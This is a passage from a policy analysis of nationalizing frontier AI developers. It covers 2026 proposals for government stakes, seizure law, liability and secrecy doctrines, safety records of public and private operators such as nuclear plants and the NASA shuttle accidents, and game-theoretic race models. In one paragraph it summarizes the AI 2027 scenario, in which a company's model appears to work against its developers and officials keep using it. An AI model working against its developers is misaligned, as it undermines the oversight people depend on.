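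A president might be able to go further under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies accept defense contracts and control the supply of essential materials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says officials could perhaps use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether they could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

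### What did politicians and companies propose in 2026?

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal in Congress, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would put a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. Each company would issue new shares until the government held 50% of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. A company like Google would first have to split off its AI business. Sanders's Senate office estimates that the government's shares would be worth $7 trillion.

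The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit.

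With half the votes, the commission could be tied only if every other shareholder voted against it. It could block most decisions that need a shareholder vote, and could usually replace directors who ignored it. Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down". His bill would come close to creating nationalized programs, though managers would still run the companies from day to day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The affected companies might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

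Trump's idea is much more modest. On June 5 he told reporters that he had discussed a public stake with AI executives. Latitude Media describes a voluntary arrangement without voting rights or board seats, similar to the government's 9.9% holding in the chipmaker Intel. The White House had published no details by July.

In April, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman later proposed that each leading US developer contribute 5% of its shares. At its March valuation, OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), such a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic has stayed out of the equity talks, although it has also suggested national funds that would own stakes in AI.

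Neither Trump's idea nor OpenAI's fund would nationalize anything, because officials would gain no vote on when to release a model. Other proposals call for outright nationalization, such as Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

### How would a seizure work?

The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2 each. The government could take all of them for about $200 million, or 51% for $102 million and still control the company. Shareholders could go to court for a higher price.

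They could also argue that the president needs permission from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it.

Buying all of Anthropic at the valuation it sought in November would have cost $1.4 trillion. Porcaro suggests the government might get control for far less by seizing only the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T share. Together, these shares control the board but carry no claim on the company's profits. Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks a court might be skeptical of such an unusual seizure.

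The cheaper seizure would also preserve more commercial incentives. Anthropic would still have outside shareholders, customers and computing bills. People it harmed could probably still sue it, though its lawyers might argue that it had become part of the government. If the government bought the whole company and moved the staff into an agency, most of those incentives would disappear.

### Which incentives would survive?

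The table assumes that a fully owned program works as a government agency and that a contractor-run program sells nothing to the public.

| Incentive | Full ownership | Contractor-run program | Compulsory direction | 50% stake with votes | Passive stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Mostly lost | Lost for acts the government ordered or insures | Partly lost for acts the government ordered | Kept | Kept |
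| Reputation | Replaced by political support | Replaced by the hope of another contract | Kept, with shared blame | Kept, plus political support | Kept |
| Business customers | Kept only if sales continue | Replaced by one government customer | Kept, but government orders come first | Kept | Kept |
| Investors | Replaced by Congress | Kept, but with little at stake | Kept | Kept, but with half the votes | Kept |
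| Revenue | Replaced by a budget, unless sales continue | Replaced by a fee | Kept | Kept, and shared with the government | Kept, and shared with the government |
| Computing commitments | Inherited, then easier to cancel | Passed to the government | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Race for market share | Lost if one program absorbs all US developers | Lost if there is only one program | Kept, unless orders cover every developer | Kept | Kept |

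### Could victims sue the government?

Suppose the program releases the office assistant in March, before the testers finish, and criminals use a leaked patient list to defraud a patient. If a company had released the assistant, the patient could sue the company for negligence.

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for many injuries that careless federal employees cause. But victims suing under the act can't rely on strict liability or collect punitive damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. The act therefore excludes two of the main reforms lawyers have proposed to make AI companies more careful.

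The act also has a discretionary function exception, which bars lawsuits over policy judgments even when officials make them badly. In 1947, two ships carrying fertilizer from a government program exploded in Texas City, Texas, killing more than 500 people. A trial court found the government negligent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims could not sue over how officials had planned the program. Congress later compensated them through a special law.

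The exception does not protect an official who breaks a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that gave their baby polio, because the family alleged that regulators had approved it without test results the rules required. If officials released the office assistant in March after weighing the risk of a leak against the benefits of an early launch, the patient would probably lose. If a regulation required them to finish the tests first, the patient would have a much better chance. A government could restore some liability by making its own safety tests mandatory. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Tort Claims Act* argues that courts have stretched the exception beyond what Congress intended.

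Even a successful lawsuit would put little financial pressure on the program. The Judgment Fund, a general Treasury account, pays most damages awarded against the United States, so the money usually would not come out of the program's budget.

### When can a contractor avoid paying?

The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't cover injuries caused by government contractors, so victims have to sue the contractor itself. It may have a defense from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a faulty design if three conditions hold:

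- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

If courts applied this to AI, a contractor that reported the leaked file and then released the model on official instructions would have a good defense, but one that hid the test result would not. The defense could therefore encourage contractors to report the dangers they found, though it would give them no reason to look for more.

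The Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from lawsuits in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation*. A contractor's employee had carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier sued the contractor for negligence. Bracewell (2026) explains that the Court allowed the suit because the government had neither required nor authorized the conduct the soldier complained about. A contractor that carelessly left its model open to hackers could probably be sued too.

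Government orders to private companies raise similar questions. Under the Defense Production Act, a company does not owe damages that result from obeying such an order. In the best-known case, an aircraft maker used this protection to excuse late deliveries, so it is less clear how far the protection extends to injuries.

### Secret evidence and government indemnities

A victim with a valid claim may still be unable to prove it, because the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The leading case began when a military aircraft crashed in Georgia in 1948 and killed several civilian observers. Their widows asked for the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. The families read the report in 2000. It described missing heat shields, and the families argued that it contained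 no military secrets. A court rejected their claim that the Air Force had committed fraud.

The state secrets privilege can also protect private companies. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly arranged flights for the CIA's secret prisoners, because the case risked exposing secrets. A government AI program could use the privilege to withhold its test results and the model's logs from victims.

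The government can also promise to pay damages that a contractor owes, which is called an indemnity. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 indemnifies companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. It covers the public's claims up to a limit, even if the contractor was grossly negligent. A 1958 law lets agencies offer similar indemnities for other unusually hazardous work, which might include frontier AI.

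An indemnity solves part of the judgment-proof problem, since victims can collect more than the contractor owns. But the contractor no longer loses money when it harms them. Congress partly replaced that incentive in 1988 by letting the Department of Energy fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules. The department can also withhold their fees, and it cut the 2014 fee of the company running Los Alamos by about 90% after a drum of the laboratory's waste burst and leaked radiation.

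### Would an agency worry about its reputation?

A company with a bad reputation loses customers. A bank that distrusts the company's model can stop using it the same week, without persuading anyone else. An agency with a bad reputation loses political support instead, and Congress may cut its budget or the president may dismiss its head. These penalties can be severe, but they depend on a few politicians deciding to act. Voters have to wait for an election, in which AI is one of many issues.

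An agency may also care about harm that a company would ignore. Defrauded patients are usually not an AI developer's customers, but they can vote and complain to their representatives. Political pressure could therefore do more than customer pressure to limit harm to people who aren't customers, as long as they know what happened and live in the country.

Secrecy weakens both kinds of pressure. A government program could classify its records, and a worker who leaked them could go to prison. Companies can also keep quiet about accidents, but users can examine a public model and complain about it, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. If the government bought all of a developer's shares, the public would probably also lose the detailed disclosures that securities law requires.

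Secrecy would matter less for a model that anyone could use, because the public would still see many of its mistakes. It would matter most when officials deployed a model only inside the government, where a few members of Congress might learn of an accident but be forbidden to discuss it.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests substitutes for these incentives in a government AGI project. An expert board would have legal power to stop training or block wider use of a model. Staff could report dangers through a protected channel, and work would stop when a model crossed a set risk threshold. Unlike commercial incentives, these safeguards would work only if Congress created them and officials left them in place.

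### Who would serve the customers and answer to investors?

If the government bought a developer's shares, the company's contracts would normally continue, and its customers could still demand reliable models. Their threat to leave would be weaker if the government had also bought every other US developer, because their only alternatives would be foreign companies' models and models they could run themselves.

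If the program stopped selling to outsiders, its only customers would be government agencies. The armed forces also need reliable systems, and they can refuse a model that fails their tests. But they would have nowhere else to buy a comparable model, and like any buyer they might overlook faults that hurt only other people.

If the government fully owned the program, there would be no outside investors to sell their shares or demand faster growth. A contractor would still have shareholders, but if the government paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, those shareholders could lose little more than the fee and future contracts after an accident.

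Sanders's bill would keep outside investors but make it harder for companies to raise money. To sell 10 new shares, a company would have to give the government another 10 for free. Investors would presumably pay less for each share, so the company might build fewer data centers.

### Who would pay the computing bills?

A program that sold nothing would need money from Congress. Anthropic's computing bill of about $70 billion for the coming year is nearly three times NASA's annual budget, but the company's revenue would cover most of it. A government that took over the company would therefore still have a strong incentive to release models for revenue.

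If officials stopped selling AI models, they would compete for a budget instead. Officials who had to ask Congress for $70 billion every year would want something impressive to show before the vote, but they could demonstrate a model without deploying it widely.

Buying a developer would not cancel its take-or-pay commitments, so the government would have to cover any shortfall, renegotiate or let the company default. New contracts would probably be more flexible. Federal officials generally can't promise money that Congress has not provided, so an agency could not easily sign commitments as long as Anthropic's. Federal contracts also usually let the government cancel for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the supplier's lost profits. With fewer fixed bills, a program would lose less money by holding a model back.

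### Would developers still race each other?

Nationalizing only one developer would leave it racing the others. Putting all US developers into one program would end their race for market share and remove the antitrust obstacle to a joint delay, but it would not end competition with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a US government project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries.

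Under Sanders's bill, the major developers would keep competing even though the government owned half of each. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. The commission could press OpenAI to postpone a model, but it could not organize a joint delay by OpenAI and Anthropic. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule, because the government's directors at every company would have the same goals.

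The commission would also have a financial reason to want revenue. The bill authorizes spending 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion if the fund were worth $7 trillion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* notes that the bill doesn't explain how the fund would raise this money without selling shares. Dividends are the obvious source, and companies can pay larger ones if they sell more.

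### What would a passive stake change?

A passive government stake in a developer would leave in place both the commercial incentives that slow deployment and those that speed it. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, victims could still sue the company, customers could still leave, and its managers would still decide when to release a model. But creditors might worry less about reckless decisions if they expected the government to rescue a company it partly owned.

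The government's own incentives would change the most. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's market value by $10 billion, the government's 5% stake would lose $500 million. Axios notes that the government would then have a vested interest when it decided whether to limit one of OpenAI's releases. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that the government can't stay neutral toward companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them.

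The government already has a larger interest in AI profits through taxes than a 5% stake would give it. On $100 of taxable profit, a company owes $21 in federal income tax. A 5% stake would entitle the government to about $4 of the remaining $79, raising its total interest to only about $25. Sanders's 50% stake would raise it to about $60.

The stake could still influence officials more than you would expect from those figures. A developer that is losing money pays little income tax, but its shares can gain value immediately. That gain can be highly visible, as with the government's Intel shares, which had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026. If the AI shares went into accounts for individual households, as OpenAI's supporters have suggested, millions of voters would also see the price fall when officials delayed a model.

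Oversight of the government's stakes in companies is weak. When Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund in 2008, it also set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The government's current stakes have nothing similar, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

A scandal would also lower the value of the shares, so officials would gain some financial reason to prevent accidents that hurt the developer's business, but not harm that affects only third parties.

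## Have state-run operators taken more or fewer safety risks than private ones?

Other industries offer some evidence, though none closely resembles frontier AI. Publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States break environmental rules slightly more often than private ones. American nuclear plants don't seem to have become less safe when their owners began selling power on the open market. NASA lost two space shuttles while struggling to meet ambitious launch schedules.

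### Do public facilities break more rules?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same US laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of those utilities.

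A simple comparison could mislead, because public hospitals may be in poorer areas and public utilities may draw on dirtier rivers. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for each facility's size or type, water source, local income and unemployment, state, year, and earlier violations and penalties.

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Difference if publicly owned |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules during the year | 11% of facilities | 9% more likely |
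| Serious breach of clean air rules during the year | 5% of facilities | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 0.15 violations a year | 14% more |
| Missed or late water tests and reports | 0.69 violations a year | 29% more |

These differences are statistically significant but small. Among 100 public power plants, about one more would be breaking clean air rules in a given year than among 100 similar private ones. The last row is probably the best measure of management, because a utility can exceed a contamination limit through bad luck with its water source, while a missed test is usually its managers' fault.

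When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to drinking water violations, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the detailed results of that study show several differences.

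Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals, so the study provides little evidence about how a large national program would behave.

The Department of Energy's nuclear sites are a closer comparison, because many of them made weapons in secret during an arms race. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, call these sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. They also report that two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act are public. That figure is less informative than it seems, because local governments run most large sewage plants.

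### Why is it hard to punish a public agency?

Konisky and Teodoro expected public agencies to break more rules than companies because agencies find it harder to comply and face milder consequences when they don't. A company that has to install a pollution filter can often raise its prices, especially if its competitors need filters too, but an agency's manager has to persuade politicians to provide the money.

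Regulators can also threaten a public agency less effectively than a private company. A fine takes money from the public the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can close a town's only water supply. Agencies may have powerful allies as well. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to build a dam that threatened an endangered fish, but Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

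Among power plants and hospitals that had broken clean air rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined. Suppose a filter costs $2.2 million and the fine for not having one is $5 million. A company with a 50% chance of being fined expects to lose $2.5 million without the filter, so it buys one. A public agency whose chance is 20% lower, at 40%, expects to lose only $2 million, so it doesn't buy one.

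The evidence that regulators were more lenient toward public operators is limited to fines. Public plants and hospitals were almost as likely as private ones to receive some kind of penalty or warning. Regulators took formal action against public water utilities slightly less often than against private ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Besides privatization, Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions two possible remedies, stronger incentives and more help for agencies that want to comply.

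### What happened when nuclear plants began selling power on the market?

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices largely to cover the utilities' costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

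Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at unsold reactors over the same period. If fires fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer fires a year. Nationwide improvements don't distort the estimate, because they affect both groups.

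Safety improved after the sales. Hausman (2014) reports that the plants had fewer sudden unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants were also producing more electricity, which could have led to more accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and a $4 million repair would cut the chance of a 60-day shutdown from 20% to 10%. The repair saves an expected $6 million in lost profits, so an owner who sells power at market prices will pay for it. An owner whose regulated prices cover its costs even during a shutdown has less reason to.

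Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged part of this finding. They corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms.

The dispute concerns only one of the safety measures, and Lei and Tsai do not report that the sales made plants more dangerous. It therefore seems best to keep the cautious wording of an earlier version of the research, in which Hausman (2011) concluded that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased".

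Most of the utilities that sold reactors were already private companies, so the sales show what happened when the profit motive became stronger, not how government and private ownership compare. The old utilities resemble a government contractor that receives its costs plus a fee, since neither loses much when work stops.

Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator. Owners feared shutdowns partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close an unsafe plant. Careful review before a plant opens may also help. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licenses had taken longer to review later reported fewer safety problems, even after adjusting for many other differences. The study can't prove that the longer reviews caused this, but it is some of the only evidence linking a delay before deployment to safer operation afterwards.

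### Challenger and the promise of routine flights

NASA had no shareholders, but it had advertised the shuttle as a way to make space travel routine and economical, which required frequent flights. An early plan called for one a week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that even this number had strained the program.

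Astronauts were getting less time to train in simulators. After cuts to the spare parts budget, workers had to take parts from one shuttle to prepare another. Before Challenger's last flight, they did this for 45 of the roughly 300 parts it needed, and each exchange risked damaging something.

The schedule also left too little time to learn from earlier flights. NASA held its formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, an inspection of that shuttle's booster rockets found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the rocket. On January 28, 1986, an O-ring on Challenger failed and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

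The night before the space shuttle Challenger's final launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. A contractor can find it hard to refuse a government customer that provides much of its business.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed it to launch that day. NASA's managers were trying to meet targets the agency had adopted years earlier. Politics did affect some other flights. NASA added a senator to one crew and a congressman to another at a late stage, and one manager testified that political advantages had outweighed the team's objections to late changes.

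The Challenger accident is only partly a case of schedule pressure without a profit motive, because NASA was selling launches to satellite companies. The commission that investigated the accident traced some of the pressure to NASA's commitments to these companies. After an engine problem stopped one launch, NASA moved a commercial satellite onto the next flight to please its customers, which delayed the three or four flights after that.

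### Columbia and a date nobody would move

The Columbia accident is easier to separate from commercial incentives, because NASA had stopped launching commercial satellites on the shuttle after the Challenger accident. In 2002, NASA mainly had to satisfy the government that funded it. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes NASA as "on probation" with the White House and Congress. To regain their confidence, NASA planned to launch an important section of the station by February 19, 2004.

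NASA's deadline was realistic when the agency chose it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the deadline. By late summer 2002, it needed to prepare and launch 10 flights in less than 16 months. Managers reduced some tests, postponed others and scheduled work over the holidays. Headquarters sent them a screen saver that counted down to the deadline.

Pieces of insulating foam kept falling off the space shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules prohibited this because the foam could damage the shuttle's heat shield. But with each safe landing, engineers and managers became more inclined to treat the foam as a maintenance problem rather than a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

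In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets on another shuttle, Atlantis. NASA had formally classified every earlier known foam loss from the same part of the tank as an anomaly, which meant it had to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers ordered a study instead, and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights.

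On the second of those flights, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. Managers declined to request pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and the head of the mission's management team asked about the foam mainly to learn how it would affect the next flight. Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The board could not prove that the deadline caused these decisions, but it concluded that the deadline had influenced many decisions before the launch and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Senior managers denied undue pressure, workers reported it, and the board sided with the workers. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman as saying that the two groups had contradicted each other "to a person". Anyone investigating a similar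 program should therefore interview workers as well as leaders.

NASA had a strong reason to prevent accidents, since each one grounded the remaining shuttles for more than two years. Fear of shutdowns seems to have made nuclear plant operators careful, but NASA's managers had convinced themselves that the foam was harmless. The threat of a long shutdown encourages people to prevent only the accidents they think could happen.

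The space shuttle had no private equivalent, so we can't tell whether a company would have done better. Private companies also make dangerous decisions under schedule pressure. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX after Airbus began selling a more efficient airliner, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### How much do these cases tell us about frontier AI?

The statistical studies measure fairly common problems, such as late water tests and emergency shutdowns. The worst danger from frontier AI is a rare catastrophe, and an operator that prevents common problems may still neglect rare ones.

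Even a long safety record is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each private reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year, and each government reactor has twice that chance. If each group has 50 reactors and runs them for 20 years, there is about a 74% chance that neither group has a disaster, in which case their records would not show the difference in risk. The two worst nuclear accidents don't settle the question either, since Chernobyl was a Soviet government plant and Fukushima was a private Japanese one.

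Nuclear owners also faced a regulator with inspectors, detailed rules and the power to close a plant. The United States has no equivalent for AI. Hausman's findings therefore don't show that profit would make an AI developer careful without such a regulator. Nuclear regulation is also changing. In 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised that the agency would not be "an impediment to nuclear deployment", though he also said it would not take shortcuts on safety.

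AI models are also replaced much sooner than reactors. A reactor can earn money for decades, so its owner has a good reason to keep it in working order. Hausman warns that this reason may disappear when a plant is about to close, because few future profits remain to protect. An AI model due to be replaced in four months is always close to retirement. If a regulator took it off the market, the developer would lose at most four months of sales and could sell an older model in the meantime. The developer would lose much more if the order also stopped its next model.

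Rapid change also makes past success a worse guide to safety. NASA's managers relied too heavily on the record of 112 flights in similar vehicles. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster has even less reason to relax its tests for the sixth, which may have new capabilities.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation for leniency applies to any program that a government both owns and regulates. Their numbers are harder to apply to frontier AI, because a local water utility provides a familiar service under detailed rules, and nobody has written comparable rules for AI.

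The shuttle accidents may be the most useful comparison, because the pressure to keep to a schedule didn't depend on who owned the program or how much money it made. NASA had promised results to the people who controlled its budget, and admitting a delay seemed more dangerous than flying with a familiar fault. Companies can put themselves in the same position, as OpenAI reportedly did with the launch of GPT-4o.

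## Would losing commercial incentives slow or speed deployment?

NASA rushed shuttle flights without a profit motive, so removing profit doesn't guarantee caution. A government-owned AI program would probably release its best models to the public later than companies do, but government agencies might start using those models sooner and with fewer limits. The pace would depend heavily on how much an accident could hurt the officials in charge and how close they thought a foreign rival was. In 2026, the US government pressed Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its models, then issued an order that took the company's newest model off the market.

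### Why a state program might release models later

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging all Western efforts to build AGI, provides most of the case for slower deployment. The argument has three premises:

1. A single program has no domestic rival, so it can wait without losing ground to one.
2. The government pays its bills, so it doesn't need to sell anything.
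3. A developer with no rivals and no need for sales has little reason to offer its best model to the public.

If all three are true, the program will release its models later and to fewer people than competing companies would.

The first premise is mostly right, but Forethought points out that teams inside one project could still race each other. Regulation could also slow a race between companies without merging them, so a merger might achieve less than it seems to. Merging would also end any competition between the companies to be safer.

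The second premise is the weakest, because a government that took over Anthropic would inherit its computing bills and might sell access to its models to pay them. But without domestic competitors, the government could take longer over each release.

The third premise is more secure. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and a single project would lack that pressure. Forethought considers this a danger because everyone outside the project would have weaker AI than the people running it. Officials could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but could cancel that arrangement at any time.

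### Why it might deploy them sooner

The opposite argument is that a state program would face fewer pressures to delay deployment. No insurer or business customer could make it finish a test, and people harmed by its models could not easily sue it, so an accident would harm the program less than it would harm a company. Its officials would also compare their progress with a foreign rival's, most likely China's, and might see a delay as a danger to the country.

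A state program's freedom from lawsuits, insurers and customers may matter less than this argument suggests. These pressures barely restrain companies from risking a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Losing them would matter more for everyday harms, such as a chatbot that endangers children.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the foreign rival. American companies already compete with Chinese ones, but a company that comes second can still earn a good profit, whereas a government may think that coming second would leave it at a rival's mercy.

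### How a race between countries works

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose how fast to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks.

One country will finish first and receive A, while the other receives the smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of a catastrophe.

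Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Choices | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c = 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it happens whenever

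(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here the left side is 1.6. When c = 3, neither country gains by accelerating if the other holds back, so restraint can last. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would bear the risk of a catastrophe either way. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need a way to check on each other.

In a longer version of the model, countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country has to commit to one pace for the whole race, both can keep to the baseline when

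[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is what a country earns each round if both go slowly, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. Take c = 1 again. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, going slowly has to earn only about 0.07 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 0.6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer.

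Nationalization could make a race worse by removing a commercial incentive to go slowly. When customers pay more for reliable products, going slowly becomes more profitable. A country whose program had no customers would lose that incentive, unless its agencies valued reliability just as much.

The RAND model can't show whether nationalization would intensify the race, because it assumes that governments already direct their countries' companies. It also combines the benefits of developing AGI with those of using it, so it doesn't show when a finished AI model would be deployed. And it assumes that both countries view the risks the same way, though one government might think AGI far more dangerous than the other does.

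Forethought suggests that nationalization could increase the US lead by putting all American computing power into one project. A longer lead would allow more time for safety. For example, if the lead grew from six months to ten, the project could spend eight months on tests and still finish first. But if China responded by merging its own projects and cut the lead to four months, eight months of tests would put the United States behind.

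Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, but politicians who created it to beat China might find it hard to pause. Although Forethought calls the overall effect unclear, its best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify.

### Two approvals or one?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to have companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI under government rules. One advantage he sees is that a project would need approval from both the company and the government, while a state program would need only the government's.

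Suppose the company and the government would each approve half of all risky releases, and both must approve a release before it goes ahead. If they judge independently, a quarter of the risky releases will go ahead. If they rely on the same tests and worry about the same things, the share could be close to half, and the second approval would add little protection. Requiring two approvals also blocks some useful releases, since either side can be too cautious.

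The company's veto also has to be real. If the government can force the company to cooperate, or can buy from a more willing competitor, deployment effectively needs only the government's approval.

Two well-known forecasts differ on how the government and companies would share control. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thinks a government project could protect its secrets from China and build a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety.

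In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a private company keeps its best models for its own research. When one of them appears to be working against its developers, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they continue because China is close behind, and in the other they slow down. The scenario is not evidence of what officials would do, but it treats the lead over China as the main limit on how cautious they could be.

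### Applying the release rule to a government

Choi and colleagues wrote their release rule for a company, but it is easy to adapt to a government. Replace the company's profit with V, the strategic value that officials see in using a safe model for one period. Replace its liability with P, the political cost to them of a disaster. Officials should then deploy the model at once if the risk is below

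1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)] × P/V)

As in the earlier one-company example, suppose the two periods count equally (δ = 1) and a test catches 80% of unsafe models (β = 0.8). The values of V and P below are invented.

| Decision-maker | V | P | Deploys at once up to a risk of | Tests first up to a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company in the earlier example | 1 | 4 | 24% | 56% |
| Officials with little to lose | 1 | 1 | 56% | 83% |
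| Officials who could lose their jobs | 1 | 10 | 11% | 33% |
| The same officials with a rival close behind | 5 | 10 | 38% | 71% |

A government could therefore be much more careful than a company or much less. Only the ratio of P to V matters, so if a foreign rival makes speed (V) seem five times as valuable, that cancels out a fivefold increase in the political penalty (P).

In the earlier example, immediate release was best for society up to a risk of 13.5%. Officials would choose the same limit if P were eight times V, but nothing ensures that ratio. Secrecy lowers P, and so does a long delay between the decision and the harm, since the officials responsible may have left by then. A free press, an independent inspector or a hostile congressional committee would raise P.

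A high V can be justified. If an adversary really is about to gain a dangerous advantage, the public also benefits from moving quickly, so society's own limit would be higher. Officials become reckless when they overestimate the threat, which may happen if the people who assess it also run the program.

State control could also change how well models are tested. Government weapons scientists know things about nuclear and biological weapons that a company's testers don't, so they might catch more faults. But a secret program would lose many of the outside researchers and users who find problems.

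### Public release and government use may move in opposite directions

V and P for the same model can vary greatly with who uses it. A government gets most of a model's military value by using the model itself. Releasing it to the public adds less military value and may let foreign governments study it or use it against the country that built it. An accident with a public model is also more visible than one with a model on a classified network.

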